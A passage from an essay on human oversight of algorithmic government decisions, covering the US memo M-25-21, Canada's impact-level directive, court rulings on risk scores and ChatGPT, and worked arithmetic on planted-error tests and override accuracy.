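- deciding who can receive federal benefits, detecting fraud and imposing penalties
- translating language when the translation directly informs an agency's decision.

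The last item contrasts with the AI Act, whose preamble gives the translation of initial documents as an example of preparatory work. The American presumption seems safer, because a mistranslated date in an asylum interview can make an honest person appear to contradict herself.

Under M-25-21, agencies must test high-impact systems before using them, assess their effects, monitor them, train staff and provide human oversight that is "suitable" for the use. People affected should have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, but only "when appropriate". M-25-21 doesn't define "suitable" or "when appropriate", and it doesn't explain how to tell whether an output is a principal basis for a decision or one consideration among many.

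An official can decide that a presumed high-impact use doesn't meet the definition, but must explain the decision in writing to the agency's chief AI officer. The chief AI officer can also waive a safeguard that would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. The agency must publish a summary of each such decision and waiver, unless another law or policy prevents it. Small, temporary pilots are exempt under certain conditions, although people should be able to opt out of them where possible.

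The memorandum doesn't apply to federal judges, or to state courts and state benefits agencies, which make many of the decisions most important to people's lives. It also gives individuals no rights, so a claimant who never got a proper human review would have to rely on some other law to challenge the decision.

### The April 2026 deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these safeguards in place or stop using high-impact systems that lacked them. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies and found very different results:

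| Agency | What had happened |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, but listed only one high-impact use, a tool that removes personal information |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the safeguards for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or postponed four others |
| State | Retired one use and gave no information on appeals for two others |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses as not high-impact |
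| Environmental Protection | Reclassified a records system and had not finished the safeguards for its one deployed high-impact use |
| Homeland Security and Justice | Posted no updated list |

The details of the reclassified uses don't suggest that agencies were relabelling dangerous systems to avoid the rules. The two Energy Department systems were versions of Microsoft's Copilot, a general office assistant, at a national laboratory. The environmental agency's system manages records. It's plausible that none of them served as a principal basis for decisions about people's rights, and the original labels may have been overcautious. Still, the cases show how easily an agency can remove a system from the rules by changing its own assessment.

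The missing lists are a greater concern because Homeland Security and Justice make many of the decisions in the categories that M-25-21 presumes to be high-impact. Waivers were rare in April. The Energy Department had waived an independent review for a document-search tool that it didn't classify as high-impact. An entry in a public list shows only that an agency reports having a safeguard.

### Canada's sliding scale and systems with fixed rules

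Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which most federal departments have had to follow since April 2020, requires more human involvement in decisions with more serious effects. A department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score places the system at one of four impact levels. The effects range from brief and reversible at the lowest level to permanent at the highest. Software can decide alone at the two lower levels, but a human must make the final decision at the two higher levels.

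This is more practical than requiring the same review for every case, but much depends on how a department answers the questionnaire. If the department assumes that it can easily restore a stopped payment, the system may score low enough to need no human decision, even though a family could lose its home while waiting for the money. The Directive also can't ensure that the person who makes a high-level decision does more than click "approve".

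One important advantage of the Directive over M-25-21 is that it covers systems that follow fixed rules as well as those that learn from data. M-25-21 excludes any system whose behaviour depends only on rules that people have written. Robodebt ran on such a rule, so M-25-21 wouldn't have covered it even if an American federal agency had run it. The preamble to the EU's AI Act contains a similar exclusion. A law aimed at AI can therefore miss some of the worst failures of automated government.

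The GDPR is broader in this respect because it covers automated processing of personal data whether or not anyone calls it AI. The British position is less clear. The ICO's draft distinguishes between systems that evaluate people and those that apply an existing rule, such as a shop's list of accepted payment cards. Calculating a person's debt seems much closer to an evaluation, but someone could cite the card example to argue otherwise.

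### Limits that courts and legislatures set for judges

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether a judge could use a secret risk formula in sentencing. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to two offences connected with a drive-by shooting, and a commercial tool called COMPAS rated him high-risk. The judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because he couldn't examine how the company had weighed the information.

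The court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. Nor can a score be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report containing the scores must warn the judge about five matters:

- The company treats its method as a trade secret.
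- The scores describe groups and can't identify which individuals will reoffend.
- Researchers had not yet validated the tool on people in Wisconsin.
- Some studies raise questions about whether it rates too many minority defendants as high-risk.
- Its makers designed it for decisions by prison and probation officials, not for sentencing.

There is some evidence that warnings help. Zerilli and colleagues mention simulated trials in which telling judges about a tool's relatively low accuracy may have reduced automation bias. But the Loomis warnings don't include an accuracy figure, and the students in the flight simulator followed wrong instructions despite a general warning.

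The court upheld the sentence. The trial judge had said that he used the score only to support conclusions he had already reached, and that he would have imposed the same sentence without it. That may well be true, but nobody can test it, and a judge could sincerely believe it even if the score had anchored his judgment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so the ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts.

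In judgment T-323 of 2024, Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed a judge's use of generative AI. The judge, in Cartagena, had ruled in January 2023 in favour of an autistic child whose family wanted a health insurer to cover treatment without extra fees. He included ChatGPT's answers to several legal questions in the ruling. The Constitutional Court found no violation of due process because he had reached his decision before consulting ChatGPT. It also held that AI must not replace a judge's own reasoning, and that judges must be open about using it and check its answers. The court ordered the council that runs the judiciary to issue guidelines, and the council published them in December 2024.

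It is sensible to ask whether the judge decided before consulting ChatGPT, but the answer is hard for an outsider to verify. A ruling can present ChatGPT's answers after the judge's reasons even if the judge read the answers first. Deciding first may also offer only limited protection, as in the Spanish experiment, if the judge can still change the decision.

A simpler Virginia statute, which took effect in July 2025, requires the judge or other official responsible for a decision to make it rather than leave it to an AI tool. It covers nearly every stage of a criminal case, from bail and prosecution to sentencing, parole and rehabilitation. The people involved can raise any objection to an AI tool that the law already allows. The statute would prevent a court from letting software set sentences, but Virginia's judges already set sentences themselves. It also doesn't address the racial gap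 that Ho found in the state's overrides, which were human decisions.

### Proving that the review was real

Under all these rules, it is hard to prove that the official considered each case. The benefits agency can produce 200 approvals with her name and the time of each click, but these don't show whether she reviewed the cases. The ICO's draft tells organisations to record how the human was involved, but an official can tick a box marked "reviewed" as quickly as she can click "approve". A better record would show which documents she opened before deciding, how long she spent on them and why she accepted or rejected the flag.

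Her overall record could show whether she meaningfully reviews the claims, provided that somebody independently checks the software's accuracy. If a recheck of a random sample showed that 5% of the flags were wrong, about 200 of the 4,000 flagged claims she sees in 20 working days would be wrongly flagged. Even if she caught only one error in ten, she would reject about 20 flags, and the chance that she would reject none is less than one in a hundred million. Approving all 4,000 flags would therefore be very strong evidence that she wasn't meaningfully reviewing the claims. Without the recheck, the agency could reply that the software was right every time.

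This evidence is much less helpful to an individual claimant, because an official who approves almost everything automatically may still have read her file with care, and a conscientious official may have been interrupted and clicked too soon. The claimant also can't calculate anything unless the agency gives her the logs.

The outcome can therefore depend on who has the burden of proof. EU law is relatively favourable to claimants because the CJEU requires organisations to be able to show that they handle personal data lawfully. In Britain, a claimant who argues that an official unlawfully surrendered her discretion to software normally has to prove it. Zerilli and colleagues expect more lawsuits over government algorithms, and courts may have to decide how much an agency must disclose before a claimant can make that argument. Even a complete log might show only that the payslips were open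 on the official's screen for two minutes before she clicked.

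## What makes human review effective

A law that requires officials to review every flag an algorithm raises doesn't ensure that they can spot the wrong ones. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that these policies assume, without evidence, that people can do this effectively. The research he reviews suggests they often can't, because they accept wrong advice and reject good advice, sometimes in biased ways.

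Green also thinks these policies themselves cause harm. An agency can answer objections to a faulty tool by promising that a person will catch its mistakes. When the person misses one, the agency and the software company can blame that person. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) describe a military example in *Humans in the Loop*. In 2017 the crew of an American destroyer lost track of which station was steering, partly because the new navigation system showed this in tiny type. The ship hit another vessel and ten sailors died. The Navy charged the captain with homicide and then committed nearly half a billion dollars to putting a modified version of the same system on its destroyers.

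### Proof before use

Green would instead require an agency to justify using the tool at all and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the tool. For example, the benefits agency whose official gets 200 flagged claims a day would first have to test officials like her on claims with known answers, at the speed the office expects. A commentary in The Parliament Magazine called for the EU's AI Act to require tests of human oversight, but the Act as passed doesn't require them.

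Crootof and her co-authors accept much of Green's evidence, but they list nine reasons for involving a person, and only some concern accuracy. A person may also be there to explain the decision, protect someone's dignity, take responsibility or slow the process down. Crootof and her co-authors want lawmakers to decide what the person is for and then regulate the whole arrangement of people, software and organisation. This fairly limits Green's test, because an official who listens to a claimant may be worth having even if she corrects no errors. But if an agency presents her as a safeguard against errors, it should have to show that she catches them.

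The evidence has also become more mixed since Green wrote. Teams in the Colorado child protection trial seem to have made better choices with a score than without one. That is evidence against any general claim that people can't use such tools well, but it doesn't weaken the case for testing each arrangement.

A successful test before launch may not predict how officials behave two years later, when they are used to the tool and have a backlog. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes oversight as a continuing process, in which some people check individual outputs while others look for patterns across many cases. Checking an output can fail in several ways, and no single measure fixes them all. The reviewer may not have the relevant information, may not notice it or may misinterpret it. Even a reviewer who recognises an error may lack the authority or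 time to correct it.

### Judging before seeing the advice

An official who records a provisional decision before seeing the software's recommendation has her own view to compare it with. In the Spanish timing experiment this gave only limited protection, because many people changed a correct judgment after seeing the wrong advice. Agudo and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with more favourable results. In one, by Green and Chen, people predicting whether defendants would miss court or be arrested were most accurate when they made a prediction both before and after seeing the algorithm's. In the other, by Buçinca and colleagues, people replacing high-carbohydrate ingredients in meals were less likely to follow wrong advice if they had answered first, though some still did.

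Committing to an answer can also make people too reluctant to change it. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* includes an analysis of 206 answers, from 27 people, that initially differed from the AI's. The more confident people were in their first answer, the less likely they were to switch, even after the researchers accounted for whether the AI was right. This reluctance to switch helps only if confident people are usually correct.

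The main drawback of requiring officials to judge a case before seeing the AI's recommendation is that a serious first judgment takes about as long as deciding without the software. Officials may also dislike the requirement, since Zerilli and colleagues found that systems designed to force people to pay attention tend to get lower ratings from their users. An agency could limit the extra time by requiring a first judgment only for refusals and other decisions that are hard to reverse.

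Recording an official's first judgment also helps an agency measure reliance on the AI, but only when that judgment differs from the AI's recommendation. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when the two agree from the start, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence.

### Showing uncertainty and gaps

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that make people consider the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Showing uncertainty is an example of the second kind. According to Agudo and colleagues, only 18% of the inmates whom Catalonia's RisCanvi rated high-risk reoffended, and the system doesn't show officials this figure. The rating could still be useful if other inmates reoffend much less often, but an official who knew the figure would be less likely to read "high risk"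 as "will probably reoffend".

An official can't tell from a general accuracy figure which recommendations are wrong, and the evidence that such figures help is weak. Crootof and colleagues cite an experiment in which the kind of warning Wisconsin's courts must give about risk scores had limited effects. The simulated trials reviewed by Zerilli and colleagues had more encouraging results.

A warning about the particular case should be more useful. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that benefits software should alert an official when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. Software could also distinguish between "no earlier contact with the agency" and "the search failed". Allegheny County's child protection workers might then have known that some of the zeros behind the scores they saw were false. Such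 warnings require good local data, and officials will start to ignore them if they appear on every file.

### Explanations

A good explanation should help an official see that a recommendation depends on a mistake, but an explanation can also make a mistake more convincing. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. When the software recommended the wrong treatment and gave a limited but easily understood explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately.

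*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with laypeople on decisions about tutoring. When the AI's suggestion was wrong and came without an explanation, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the laypeople 76%. When the wrong suggestion came with written reasoning, the tutors no longer did significantly better, so a plausible argument may have removed the modest protection their professional experience gave them.

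Explanations have worked better elsewhere, including in the experiment with law school exam questions. The useful ones probably give people something to check. An official told that "reported wages differ from the employer's record for March" can check a particular payslip, but she would have to take "this claim resembles known cases of fraud" on trust. Even the better explanation won't show what information the software left out. It also takes time to read, and she may check the explanation instead of the file.

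### Training and time

Training on a specific tool can teach officials which tasks the tool does badly and how to check its work. The JudgeGPT course in Pakistan moved judges towards tasks that are easier to check, but Mehmood and colleagues didn't test whether it helped them catch the tool's mistakes. A course that includes wrong recommendations and shows officials which ones they missed would suit their needs better. The Pakistani course took nine hours per judge, and an agency may have to repeat part of the training whenever the software changes.

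Even trained officials need time to read the case file. The EDPS says that employers should provide enough time, and partly blames Robodebt on targets that rewarded the number of debt notices over their accuracy. Giving officials five more minutes for each of 10,000 cases a year would take about 833 hours, or roughly half a full-time job. This staff time would cost little compared with many wrongful decisions. But the evidence for extra time comes mostly from experiments in which people did several tasks at once, so it doesn't show how many minutes a benefits claim needs. Extra time also won't help officials who have nothing to compare the recommendation with, or whose managers count only completed cases.

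### Making disagreement as easy as agreement

If accepting a recommendation takes one click and rejecting it takes a written justification, a tired official has a reason to accept it that is unrelated to the claimant. An agency can remove this difference by requiring a short reason either way. But for the official with 200 claims, writing for one minute per claim would take three hours and 20 minutes, nearly half her working day, and she would probably start pasting in the same sentence. It would be quicker for her to select the document that supports her decision, whether she accepts or rejects the recommendation.

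Managers can also make disagreement difficult. According to the EDPS, some managers of Polish job centres discouraged or even prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above, so caseworkers there couldn't safely use the button for changing a profile. Protecting officials would mean not penalising them for a bad outcome if they gave an honest, documented reason for departing from the advice. It would also mean examining bad outcomes in the same way when officials followed the advice, so that agreeing isn't automatically the safe choice.

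Some overrides are careless or prejudiced. Judges in Virginia and Kentucky, for example, were more likely to reject lenient recommendations for Black defendants. A rule that shielded every override from scrutiny would protect these overrides too. Managers could instead look for patterns across many overrides while leaving officials free to disagree with recommendations in individual cases.

Officials must also want to catch errors. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) treats suitable motivation as a requirement, alongside information and the power to intervene. EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. The participants were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias than from one that wasn't, and tended to put their employer's interests ahead of fairness.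 Protecting officials from their managers won't change much if the officials share their managers' priorities.

### A second reviewer

The benefit of a second reviewer depends on who can overrule the software. Suppose each official catches 60% of the AI's wrong recommendations and mistakenly overturns 10% of the correct ones. If two officials decide separately and make unrelated mistakes, the results are:

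| Rule | Wrong advice overturned | Correct advice overturned |
|---|---|---|
| One official decides | 60% | 10% |
| Either of two can overturn | 84% | 19% |
| Both must agree to overturn | 36% | 1% |

When two officials review an AI's advice, letting either one overturn it makes sense if a missed error is much worse than a needless override. If the AI is usually right, it makes sense to require both to agree before overturning its advice. Catalonia's rule that another person must validate any change could therefore improve accuracy, even though it discourages officials from disagreeing with the AI.

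Two colleagues with the same file and training will often make the same mistakes. If the second sees the first's decision, it may become another anchor. Each may also assume that the other has checked properly. Gaube and colleagues found this risk, known as diffusion of responsibility, when they mapped a hiring process with two official overseers. Separate reviews also take nearly twice as much staff time.

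A second AI system would be cheaper, but it may be poor at finding omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested language models that checked AI-written clinical notes for missing information. The researchers tried five kinds of fix, including different instructions and multiple votes, and none made the models reliable enough to use on individual notes. A court that asked a second model whether a summary had left out the tenant's letters could have the same problem.

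### Planting known errors

An agency can check whether its reviewers are paying attention by mixing in unannounced test cases whose recommendations it knows to be wrong. Reviewers often do poorly on such tests. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* cites a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted patient messages caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted mistakes, and roughly the same share of the planted omissions. Omissions may therefore be no harder for people to find than other errors, at least in short messages.

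In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the planted errors (55% of the largest and 29% of the smallest) and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct ratings. They didn't always correct the errors they noticed. They revised 21% of their own ratings when the AI was wrong and 17% when it was right. An agency that runs such a test should therefore count changed decisions as well as expressions of doubt.

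Suppose an office decides 10,000 real cases a year and mixes in 100 made-up cases, each with a wrong AI recommendation. Its officials catch 60 of the errors. With only 100 tests, their true catch rate for errors of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%. Estimates for individual officials are much less precise. An official who caught six out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 83%, a range too wide to justify disciplining anyone.

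To estimate how many real errors get through, the office needs to know how many its officials caught, as well as their 60% catch rate for planted errors. Suppose the officials overrode the AI in 1,250 real cases, and a careful recheck finds that the AI was wrong in 300 of them. If the officials catch real errors as often as planted ones, those 300 are 60% of the AI's errors, so it made about 500 and they missed about 200. Allowing for the uncertainty in the catch rate, they missed between about 135 and 300.

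This estimate depends on the planted errors being as hard to catch as the real ones. If the office planted obvious mistakes, and its officials catch only 30% of the real errors, then the AI made 1,000 errors and they missed 700. The tests also can't include kinds of error that nobody has thought of. Basing the tests on mistakes found through appeals and random rechecks would make them more realistic.

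Catching errors is also only half of the job. The other 950 overrides replaced correct recommendations with wrong decisions:

| In 10,000 real cases | AI was right | AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Official accepted the advice | 8,550 | 200 |
| Official overrode it | 950 | 300 |

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) calls the 300 overrides that fixed an AI error "corrective overrides" and the 950 that introduced an error "detrimental overrides". The AI alone would have been right in 95% of cases, but after review the office is right in only 88.5%. To raise accuracy while still correcting 300 errors, the officials would have to overturn fewer than about 3.2% of the correct recommendations. The limit is this low because there are 19 times as many correct recommendations as wrong ones. If two officials had to agree on each override, and their mistakes were unrelated, they would correct 180 errors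 and cause 95, and accuracy would rise to almost 96%.

Whether the overrides were worthwhile could depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If the AI recommended stopping a benefit in all 1,250 cases and the officials kept paying, the overrides would be worthwhile as long as a wrongful stop were more than about 3.2 times as bad as a wrongful payment.

Planting errors takes staff time, and the office has to make sure that a fictional claimant never receives a real payment or letter. A court can't put a fictional defendant in front of a judge, but it could use old cases with altered recommendations in training, as long as the judges didn't remember them. But judges who know they are being tested may be more careful than usual.

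### Withholding advice at random

To learn how well officials would do without the AI, which planted errors can't show, the office could hide the recommendation in a random 500 of its 10,000 cases, then have someone recheck those decisions and 500 made with the recommendation. The estimated difference in accuracy would be uncertain by about four percentage points either way, so the trial could detect a large effect but not a small one. Dane County and Colorado ran trials on this principle.

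When an office randomly withholds the AI recommendation in 500 cases, the people in those cases might get worse decisions if the advice is good, and everyone else gets worse decisions if it is bad. A random split seems fair while the office doesn't know whether the advice is good, and it could exclude emergencies. Officials may also learn to guess the missing recommendation, as the commissioner in Dane County did.

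Deciding some cases without AI may help officials keep skills they would otherwise lose. It also lets them find errors in cases the software would not have flagged. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food benefits in which the AI detected fewer errors than the main analysis assumed. Reviewing only the flagged cases brought 17 jurisdictions to their target error rate, and adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 25. More jurisdictions also reached the target when reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, rather than 60% of them. The number rose from 17 to 21 when they reviewed only flagged cases, and from 24 to 27 when they also did ordinary reviews.

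### Appeals to someone who hasn't seen the recommendation

An official hearing an appeal is less likely to repeat the software's mistake if she decides from the evidence before seeing its recommendation. Support for this comes mainly from research on anchoring, not from trials of real appeals. It is also hard to arrange, because the file usually includes the original decision, which may reveal the recommendation, and a claimant challenging a risk score can hardly avoid mentioning it.

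The official who hears an appeal could record a decision based on the underlying evidence before reading the software's recommendation and the first official's reasons. She could then report what the software got wrong, so that the agency can correct other cases with the same fault. This takes about as much work as deciding the case again. The agency should also send her a random sample of cases that nobody appealed, because many people with good claims never appeal.

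### When to withdraw the tool

Green considers both how much discretion a decision requires and how trustworthy the tool is. If a tool is too unreliable to act alone and officials can't catch its errors, the agency should withdraw it, because the risk was acceptable only if they could. The case for withdrawal is strongest when a mistake could mean detention, deportation or the loss of a child. It is also strong when the tool measures the wrong thing, such as the chance that a county will remove a child from home instead of whether the child is safe. Human review also can't justify an unlawful rule like Robodebt's income averaging.

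Weak review can instead be a reason to improve the tool and give officials less discretion. This makes sense if the law allows it, the decision has a checkable answer, tests show that the tool is more accurate than officials, most overrides are wrong, and the agency can reverse mistakes quickly. The office with 10,000 cases may meet these conditions. It could allow overrides only when an official has evidence that the software lacked, or when a colleague agrees. It should first check that the AI's 95% accuracy holds for different groups of claimants, since the officials' 300 good overrides might be mostly in a group for which the AI is often wrong.

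The cases officials decide without AI advice help show whether the office should keep using the AI in the meantime. If officials are right 80% of the time on their own, the AI is helping them reach 88.5%, and the office should keep it while reducing bad overrides. If they are right 93% of the time on their own, the AI is making their decisions worse, and the office would do better to switch it off unless it can limit overrides.
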